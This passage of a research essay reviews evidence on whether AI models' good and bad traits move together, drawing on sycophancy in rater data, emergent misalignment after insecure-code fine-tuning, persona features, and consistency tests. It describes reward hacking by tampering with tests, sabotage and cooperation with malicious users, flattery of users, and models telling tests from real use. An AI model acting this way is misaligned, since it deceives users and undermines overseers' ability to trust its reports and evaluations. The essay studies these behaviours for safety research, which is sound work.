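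A person who did this would have to worry that Anna and Bill might compare answers. The model's score for its answer to Anna doesn't depend on its answer to Bill, so it loses nothing if they do. Such a model is consistent in that it reliably agrees with whoever is talking, but this makes its honesty depend on the listener.

A model can flatter people by matching their tone as well as their opinions. According to *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), PRISM participants who wrote more toxic messages also rated toxic replies higher, so their ratings reward a model for being toxic with toxic users.

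Ethan Perez and colleagues drew attention to sycophancy in early language models, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found it in five AI assistants. Sharma's group also found that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, which suggested that preference data partly caused the sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the updated model was sycophantic.

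More recent measurements make the raters look less guilty. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its verdicts matched those of most human judges in about 92% of 299 test cases. They then compared preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF, in Chatbot Arena and in Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by people in five countries:

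| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, the datasets differed sharply. In Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't generally want flattery, but that some groups reward it in some situations.

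A weak preference can have a large effect after training. Where two Chatbot Arena responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time, a lead of 0.36 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. If that lead were the same for every prompt and $\beta$ were 1, the best possible model would choose the agreeable response 59% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would do so 97% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these labels, so they can't say how far actual training goes in this direction. They warn that a model might learn to agree in general from raters who rewarded agreement only because the user was right.

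They also tested 14 released models on 3,298 messages that invited agreement. Without information about the user, models wrongly agreed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. Models also gave in more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34% of the time on average) than to users who seemed open to it (14%). People presumably also flatter more when the listener seems unwilling to hear disagreement.

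### Whether raters can reward candour

Developers can reply that sycophancy comes from particular rewards, which they can change. They can give raters written instructions to prefer a truthful correction to a pleasant mistake. Wang and colleagues found that clearer guidelines, closer checks and the removal of unreliable raters increased agreement about helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71. They didn't separate the effects of these changes, and they and their contractor eventually discarded about half of all the ratings.

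Expert raters can help because a lawyer is less likely to be fooled by an invented court case. The HelpSteer2 raters had no expertise in programming, so Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code. But a lawyer may be no better than anyone else at judging medical advice, and expertise helps less with Anna's and Bill's politics.

Developers can also correct the data afterwards. Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena data, which made the resulting model much safer without making it worse at other things.

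Training a model on written principles can make it more or less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 attractive values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The scheme for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote schemes that favoured the opposite of each value, and trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each scheme. Models trained to show the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

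The effect is modest, but it matters for unity of character. A developer who asks for more kindness may get less honesty if the instructions describe kindness as not contradicting people. A better scheme could define kindness to include tactful correction. If every rater also applied the rule that a model should tell the truth no matter who asks, training on their judgments would encourage the model to give Anna and Bill the same answer.

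Some models almost never gave way in these tests, so sycophancy isn't inevitable, but we can't tell from the tests which part of their training prevented it. As Lambert notes, outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour follows from what its raters were told to reward.

### How little of a model's conduct a rater sees

Even a conscientious rater sees very little of what a model does. In HelpSteer2, about 29% of the prompts contain earlier turns of a conversation, and the two responses to a prompt always come from different sources. Chatbot Arena voters also usually compare two different models. PRISM participants had about six conversations each, and the typical opening reply was 57 words. They could notice that a reply was evasive, but not that the same model had told someone else the opposite.

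Researchers have done more to follow the raters. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that most early preference datasets don't identify users in a way that links their ratings over time. For that study, researchers trained models on the PRISM ratings, then returned to some of the raters to test models tailored to their individual preferences. Knowing who gave each rating helps developers fit a model to a person, but it doesn't show that person more of any one model's behavior.

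Published methods combine judgments from many conversations. Chatbot Arena turns many votes into one rating for each model. Chen and colleagues' averages give each model something like separate reputations for factuality and safety. But each participant judged one reply at a time and never saw these averages. If a model flattered Anna in one conversation and Bill in another, both might rate it highly, and averaging would give it an excellent reputation.

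Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test comes closer to detecting such a model because it sends the same message with different descriptions of the user and compares the results. The grader still scores each response separately, so the contradiction shows up only in the comparison. Developers could also show one rater a model's answers to both Anna and Bill and ask for a single judgment of the pair. Contradictory answers would then lower the score, even if each was pleasant by itself.

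### What correlations between ratings cannot show

To learn whether raters treat honesty and kindness as complementary, researchers would have to vary the two independently and check whether honesty adds more to the overall score of a kind response than to that of an unkind one. A correlation between the two in human ratings, even one of 0.9, wouldn't be enough. Chen and colleagues' main analysis can't test for this either, because it simply adds up the contributions of a response's features.

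The results on sycophancy are only weak evidence about how virtues interact. In Community Alignment, agreeing with the user helped a response slightly when the user's factual claim was right and hurt it slightly when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong. This may mean that raters valued warmth more when it was also honest. But in Chatbot Arena, agreement helped more with the wrong moral or personal claims than with the right factual ones. The two kinds of claim also differ in subject, so the effect of honesty can't be isolated by comparing them.

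It also matters that the 0.94 correlation in HelpSteer2 is across responses, while the 0.92 in PRISM is across models. If two models were each honest and kind in half of their responses and neither in the other half, honesty and kindness would be perfectly correlated across responses, but each model would be like the drinker whose virtues come and go together.

A very high correlation can even make it harder to teach a model one virtue separately from another. If correct answers are nearly always the ones that seem helpful, the reward model can't learn from most comparisons which of the two qualities led raters to prefer an answer. At a correlation of 0.94, only about 11% of the variation in correctness is independent of helpfulness. The informative cases are the few in which an answer has one quality without the other, such as a reassuring answer that is false, and raters are most easily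 fooled in these cases.

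## Training experiments: how a model's traits come to move together

Rewarding a model for accurate answers to legal questions may also make it kinder if accuracy and kindness are already linked inside the model. Researchers have learned most about such links by training models to do something bad in one area and then testing for bad behaviour in others.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small, specialised set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help with a program, and the reply gave code with a security flaw and did not disclose it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what to do when bored. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers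 called this emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense didn't count.

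A control experiment suggested that the insecure code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. Betley's group kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. After this training, the broad misalignment was largely absent. A teacher who writes flawed code for a class is being helpful, but a programmer who slips the same flaw into a client's program may well be untrustworthy in other ways. Fine-tuning seems to change a model as if it had inferred the character of whoever wrote the code.

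Later work raises doubts about the control. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the classroom examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers worded the questions like the classroom requests, it gave misaligned answers to some of them, though GPT-4o did not. Nadaf repeated both kinds of training on a smaller open model. The misalignment rate was 1.8% to 5.2% after the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the classroom version, so the control didn't reduce misalignment in that model.

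Bad behaviour can also spread across subjects but appear only on certain occasions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that when Betley's group trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. Its traits change together, like those of a person whose virtues all lapse when he drinks, but someone who never uses the trigger won't see this.

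### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain emergent misalignment by how developers train chatbots. A model that predicts text has to represent the people in it, because the next line of a quarrel depends on what the speakers know and want. Pretraining therefore teaches the model many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AIs from stories. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

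One version of the idea treats training as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious and $W$ the hypothesis that it means well. After a reply $y$ to a request $x$, the odds become

$$\frac{P(M \mid x,y)}{P(W \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x,M)}{P(y \mid x,W)}$$

Suppose the odds of malice start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to slip in a flaw. Three flawed replies then make the two hypotheses equally likely. But if the user asked for the flaw, both programmers would probably supply it, so each flawed reply would multiply the odds by a number close to 1 and hardly change them, as in the classroom control.

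Taken literally, this idea predicts more misalignment than the experiment found. Even if each flawed reply were only 1% more likely to come from a malicious programmer, 6,000 of them would multiply the odds that the programmer was malicious by more than $10^{25}$. Yet only a fifth of the model's answers were misaligned, even on the selected questions. The low rate doesn't refute the idea, because a malicious character might behave innocently most of the time, and a careless programmer also writes insecure code. But Marks and colleagues also consider the literal version somewhat too strong.

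Developers can use the same reasoning to stop bad behaviour from spreading. In "inoculation prompting", they add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and the model then shows much less of it elsewhere. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. However, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* mentions another explanation, from researchers who introduced the method. They suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. This effect would not depend on what the request implies about the Assistant's character.

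Evidence from inside models supports the persona account more directly. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for directions in these numbers that correspond to particular ideas, and then strengthen or weaken them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one such direction, a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening it made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. According to Marks and colleagues, it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. They cite Christina Lu and colleagues, who studied another direction, which runs from the Assistant's usual manner to very different characters. Lu's group found it in models that had only been pretrained, where it seems to represent helpful,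 professional people.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this account covers. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging, even though none of those characters wants to keep anyone talking. Similarly, a model trained to win approval might show Anna and Bill different characters, each sharing that user's views. The account may also fit less well as developers do more post-training, although Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed this happening during 2025. Finally, researchers may find representations kept from pretraining easier to interpret than those acquired later, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is.

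### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested the account by intervening on both sides of it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions. Nadaf generated responses and had the model read each one twice, first with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was the same both times, so any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker.

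This produced a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four subjects. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that two subspaces are identical, they overlapped at 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. The model therefore represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in partly the same way. Nadaf then fine-tuned it on bad advice and counted misaligned answers to questions on other subjects:

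| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tune with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tune with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Add the persona subspace to the original model, with increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

The intervention that reduced misalignment to 0.0% also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it was not a precise cure. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to portray a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model answered, misalignment fell by only about a third.

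The results of adding the subspace are easier to interpret, because the model had never seen the bad advice. A direction derived from the words "dangerously reckless" should make a model reckless, but this single adjustment did so across unrelated subjects, while a random adjustment of the same size had no effect. The model seems to have something like a general recklessness, which training on one subject can increase across all of them.

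This doesn't show that the link came from pretraining. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, which may have taught it to treat all kinds of harm as one thing. The persona subspace also overlaps considerably with the direction for the Assistant. Nadaf got the same 0.0% after excluding that overlap, but says that only repeating the experiment on the purely pretrained model could show where the structure came from. All the measurements also come from a single model.

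### When the characters blur

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that a model whose character turns bad after fine-tuning also partly loses its ability to play other characters. It should keep this ability if fine-tuning simply replaced a good character with a bad one. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and put each question to each character ten times. They tested four families of models, comparing the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

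The models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Characters also contradicted themselves more. Costa and Vicente's measure of how stable the repeated answers were fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. The models hadn't simply become less capable, because they did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

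Most insecure models, answering without a role, rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated both low when they played toxic characters. Costa and Vicente conclude that selecting a bad character can't fully explain the change. But a manipulative character might well claim on a questionnaire to care about fairness.

If Costa and Vicente are right, traits could sometimes move together because the model has stopped distinguishing between them. This would be a poor sort of unity. A person with a good character is both honest and kind but can still tell the two traits apart, and gives the same answer when asked again.

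### How far a trait spreads

Emergent misalignment can seem like a switch, but the amount of spread varies in a fairly regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured the same trait in others. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of the trait in the subject of the training examples and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in a new subject. They found that

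$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing the usual training settings mostly moved a model along the line, so a model whose bad behaviour spread less had generally also learned less of it. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's results from the other four, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice.

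Training only part of the network changed the slope, $\beta$, for unsafe advice. A model processes text in a sequence of layers. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, $\beta$ was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose that in both cases half the medical answers and 21% of the do-it-yourself answers are unsafe. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate rises to 43% with the higher slope and 33% with the lower one. The link between subjects therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, and they can weaken it.

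Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to others. Models trained to flatter people about law flattered them about as often about money or sport, whichever layers the researchers trained. If preference training works the same way, raters who reward flattery in one subject may make a model flatter people in all of them. But these models learned from examples that consistently showed flattery, whereas raters favour agreement only slightly, and in some settings not at all.

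Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a way to teach a model bad advice in one area without making it behave worse in others. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the bad advice as well as the others did but still behaved much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more misaligned it became.

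Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions would bring out the worst answers. The model's activations for a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores, and the method worked even with activations from the purely pretrained model. This supports the view that part of the pattern comes from pretraining. The misaligned model was also worse on some questions than on others, whereas a single wicked character taking over might have made it equally bad on all of them.

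### Good examples and realistic training

Most of this evidence concerns vices. If training on one virtue strengthened others, a rater who noticed only honesty could still make a model kinder. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples written to fit a constitution (a list of ethical principles). The examples left out certain categories of harm, but the model became significantly safer in those categories too. The researchers also compared constitutions with different ethical perspectives. Those that worked best on familiar prompts didn't always work best on unfamiliar ones, so developers can't choose principles only by how well a model does on the training material.

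These tests measured one broad trait, avoiding harm, across several categories, so they support cross-situational consistency more strongly than they support unity of character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour in other domains, in other kinds of test and under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is encouraging, but the training rewarded general good traits, so it isn't the reverse of teaching a model one narrow vice.

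In the work on the toxic persona, fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data had nothing to do with ethics. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to behave well, so the harmless examples may just have restored a character that was still there, and the result doesn't prove that virtues spread as easily as vices. A stricter test would begin with a pretrained model, teach it only to admit mistakes, and then check whether it became kinder or fairer.

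Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking, which arises in ordinary training rather than from artificial material such as insecure code or deliberately bad advice. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests its program has to pass. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic actually used. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When they told it during training that the cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

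MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the misaligned model standard RLHF safety training on conversational prompts. Afterward, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned on longer tasks that involved software tools. The correction didn't spread as far as the bad traits, which had begun in coding. This is evidence that approval in one setting doesn't always produce good character in others. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests that developers need to correct a model in more kinds of situation than the one where the misalignment began.

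### Human judgment in the text a model reads

If pretraining links traits, something in the text must cause the link. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for that cause. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to other questions were misaligned. They then found features that could make a well-behaved model misaligned when strengthened. The most powerful one, which responds to attempts to make a chatbot play an evil character, produced misalignment in 62% of answers.

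Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many described villains, manipulation or the domination of other people, and others were simply sarcastic. The documents came from a public collection that is probably similar to the models' training text, which the developers haven't published. The search shows what the features respond to, but not that training on such documents created them.

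Fine-tuning on the documents themselves didn't cause clear misalignment. Even after a language model had tidied them and matched each with a question, the rate of misaligned answers was at most 4.6%, and nearly a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Similar questions and answers based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0% in the same model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of Assistant, and that a story about a villain doesn't do this because the villain isn't the one answering the user.

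Changing the pretraining text is a better test of cause and effect. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of text describing either badly behaved or well-behaved AIs. After post-training, the assistants behaved worse or better accordingly. Marks and colleagues therefore favour training models on stories about admirable AIs. They also regard the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then brings out.

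Human judgment may enter a model through its training text, even if nobody rates its answers. People write about one another in gossip, obituaries, court reports and novels, and they often describe a person as good or bad all round. A villain who cheats his partners is usually cruel to his servants too. Linking dishonesty with cruelty therefore helps a model predict such text, just as linking thunder with rain does.

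Traits may go together even more strongly in the training text than they do in people. In the Columbia tests, a child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another. If writers are prone to the halo effect, as Thorndike's officers were, the characters in their texts will be more consistent than the children were, and a model that imitates those characters might be too. To test this, researchers could compare how strongly traits go together in descriptions of people, in the same people's measured conduct and in models trained on the descriptions.

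Partner choice might then have influenced language models indirectly. People have reason to talk about character because they need to know whom to trust, and models learn from what people write. But this is a conjecture about why traits go together in text. They could also go together because some real people are both dishonest and cruel, or because a story is easier to follow when its villain is thoroughly bad. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

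### Changing the raters and nothing else

Training on human ratings changes several traits at once. In *PRISM-X*, it raised models' scores on a ten-point scale by 0.50 points for sycophancy, 0.63 for seeking a relationship with the user and 0.46 for being specific, and it made the models slightly less opinionated. But raters may have rewarded each of these traits separately, so the traits may not be linked inside the model. To detect such a link, researchers have to test a trait that the ratings didn't reward.

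Votes on a chemistry question-and-answer site hint that ordinary human judgments can have wider effects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to the same questions. Both sets made the models broadly misaligned, but the lowest-voted answers did so more. The votes therefore reflected something that mattered outside chemistry, perhaps because people vote against careless or rude answers. Since the highest-voted answers also caused misalignment, part of the effect presumably came from weakening the models' earlier safety training. The result is also hard to reconcile with Vetter and colleagues' failure to produce misalignment with human-written documents, unless it matters that the chemistry texts were actual answers to questions.

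*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each demographic group's ratings, and repeated this with seven models. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model, and then scored the copies for toxicity and emotional awareness. The experiment can show whose ratings make a model more polite, but not whether raters who judge the whole person produce a more unified character than raters who judge each act separately.

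*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares eight models, made by combining two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The preferences in one dataset came from people and those in the other from GPT-4. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so a difference between models trained on different datasets could come from the prompts, the responses or the source of the preferences.

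No published experiment appears to have changed only how raters judge character. Such an experiment would start with a single pretrained model, trained further only enough to answer questions. All raters would see the same conversations, each containing two separate tasks, such as answering a legal question and reporting the result of a software test. One panel would judge the tasks separately and add up the scores. Another would judge the whole conversation as the conduct of one agent, and give little credit for a good legal answer if the test report was false. Both panels would have to prefer honest answers to dishonest ones equally strongly on average. Otherwise the second panel might produce a more honest model merely by being stricter.

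They would then train many copies on each panel's choices and test them on conduct that neither panel had judged, such as whether they divide money fairly or admit a mistake in a medical summary. The test should include tasks on which a higher score could be earned with a lie that the experimenters could detect but raters couldn't. Many copies are needed because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently. If identically trained copies typically varied by 3 percentage points, about 16 per panel would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points.

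If both panels produced equally unified models, raters' habit of judging whole persons would add little, at least when they see two tasks at a time. If the second panel's models were more honest and fairer in the new tasks, the pressure from raters would resemble the pressure that a pooled reputation puts on people. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a model pretrained on text in which good and bad traits no longer went together, a change Nadaf suggests for preventing emergent misalignment. If the second panel's advantage disappeared in that model, that would mean raters could strengthen a link between virtues only if the pretraining text already contained one.

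## Deployed models: consistency across contexts and selection by users and developers

Until someone runs such an experiment, tests of existing models can at least show how much consistency there is to explain.

### Self-description and conduct

Asking a model about its character is the easiest way to study it, but the answers may not predict the model's behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks that psychologists have linked to personality in people. To test sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, which is about what chance would produce. Models prompted to be agreeable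 described themselves as much more agreeable but didn't become measurably more sycophantic.

Han and colleagues also compared six models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions' answers to the questionnaires varied 40% to 45% less when the researchers repeated the questions. Post-training made the models' accounts of themselves more stable, but not accurate. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from human preferences.

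Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to book a cheap trip before checking one's savings. When the questionnaire asked about the advice they would give, all 25 models rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive. Yet on dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive course more than half the time. Their advice was very stable. Even where people were evenly split, a model asked the same question 20 times gave its usual answer more than 90% of the time on average.

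Part of the problem is that a badly balanced questionnaire can record a tendency to agree as a personality. A model with this tendency may agree both that it enjoys taking risks and that it avoids them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses pairs of opposed statements to separate this tendency from personality, and concludes that most of the apparent personality comes from how it is measured. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that a questionnaire designed for language models didn't remove the problem.

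*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers to detailed questions predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, when the questions and the task were in the same session. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but held for honesty, which was measured by whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Perhaps a model that has just called itself independent-minded acts to match that description, but only within the same conversation.

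Comparing what models do in different settings is a better test of consistency than comparing their conduct with their self-descriptions. A model may describe itself wrongly and still behave consistently, just as a man who wrongly thinks he is generous may be reliably stingy.

### Changing the setting

Harman and Doris doubted that people have broad virtues because small changes in a situation can affect behaviour so much. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested four language models for a similar effect in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They put a short, irrelevant story before a moral choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Some stories were pleasant, some were neutral, and some were unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell.

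Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to make the moral choice. In a small Llama model, they lowered the probability of that choice by more than 30 percentage points on average, even where the right answer was obvious. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it in that model, so adding text of any kind probably caused much of the drop. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most slightly more than 10 points. GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, often showed no significant change.

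Changing the language can matter more. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which models voted on the same Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh:

| Model | Same answer in all four languages | "Yes" in German | "Yes" in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude | 93.8% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama | 58.3% | 65% | 58% |
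| Mistral | 50.0% | 17% | 82% |

Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so its last figure is based on few votes. It may also have understood Romansh poorly, in which case its votes are weak evidence of its character.

Models also seem to keep a recognisable moral outlook across languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared models' judgments of a set of stories in several languages, after removing the pattern that all the models shared. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the most similar set of judgments came from the same model in another language.

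Language models are consistent in some ways but not others, both in what they refuse and in how they respond to dilemmas. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), models' refusals of quite different harmful requests correlate closely enough to form a single dimension, but a model that is safe in English may be less safe in another language. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models faced with dilemmas made the same choice with and without the consequences spelled out 73% to 97% of the time. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), the values a model expressed depended on the length of its answer, and post-training didn't reliably fix this.

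Models vary a great deal in how consistent they are across situations, and more capable models tend to be more consistent. They may simply be better at recognising the same question in a different form. That skill would be useful to anyone who relies on them, but it is as much intellectual as moral.

### Long conversations

A partner can also change over time. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes conversations in which models expressed a value strongly at first, then more mildly as the user pushed in the opposite direction. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a model received an instruction at the start to favour or oppose benevolence, and the instruction's effect faded over 100 turns. Because that value came from an instruction, its fading doesn't show that a trained character would fade too.

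Christina Lu's group studied the direction in a model's activations that runs from the Assistant to other characters, and found a more worrying change. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that conversations resembling therapy moved models further from the Assistant with each turn. In one, the model was telling the user by the sixteenth turn that it wanted "just us, forever". When the researchers kept the model's activations within their usual range, it warned the user against isolation instead. A rater who sees one short exchange would miss a change like this, and people who have come to depend on the model are the most exposed to it.

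### Whether good conduct goes together

The best evidence on unity comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model has to stand by its criticism. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5. The models' averages ranged from 2.92 to 4.66.

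Models that behaved well in one way usually behaved well in others. The average correlation between two kinds of behaviour was 0.54, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Each behaviour's score was an average over about 24 scenarios, so the fairest human comparison is with Mischel and Peake's averaged measures of conscientiousness, which correlated at about 0.13. The main exception was self-preservation, which was almost unrelated to the other behaviours.

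One possible explanation for the correlations is a halo effect in the judge, Claude. Its overall scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, but the two agreed very poorly on which specific faults a response contained, as one would expect if both were scoring a general impression. However, Claude scored different conversations for different behaviours, so a halo effect could raise the correlations only if something visible in all of the conversations, such as a polished style, raised a model's score for every behaviour.

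Ability explains part of the pattern. For the 19 models with a published capability score, that score correlated at 0.72 with the general factor. If ability affects each behaviour only through this factor, the average correlation between behaviours among equally able models would be about 0.33. Developers' habits may explain much of the rest. As Petrova and Burden acknowledge, a developer that works hard on honesty probably works hard on privacy too. Its models could then do well on both, even if training for one doesn't improve the other.

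Honesty is the virtue a partner most needs to know about, but it is unclear how closely it correlates with the others. In Petrova and Burden's results, a model's score for strategic deception correlated more strongly with the general factor than any other score did. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, eight kinds of bad behaviour mostly rose together, while deception changed partly independently. The first result comes from comparing finished products from different companies, and the second from comparing changes within models. The first can therefore help a customer somewhat in choosing between products, but it doesn't show that making a given model kinder would also make it more honest.

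*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models would contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. None of the models, all from early 2025 or before, was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. The more capable models had more accurate beliefs but weren't necessarily more honest.

### Good behaviour in tests

Nearly all these figures come from tests, and models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models released since then are probably at least as good at this.

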